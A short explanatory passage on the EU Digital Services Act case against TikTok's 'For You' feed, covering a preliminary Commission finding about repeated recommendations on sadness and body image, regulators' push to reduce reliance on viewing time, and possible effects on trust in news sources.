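Regulators may find the Digital Services Act easier to use, because it lets them challenge how a platform assesses and reduces risks without proving manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reports a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 against TikTok for repeatedly recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want the feed to stop relying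 on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The case concerns mental health, but the proposed changes would also affect trust in outside sources. A feed that ignored viewing time would gain less from recommending attacks on newspapers merely because those attacks keep people watching, though it could still show them to users who ask for them.
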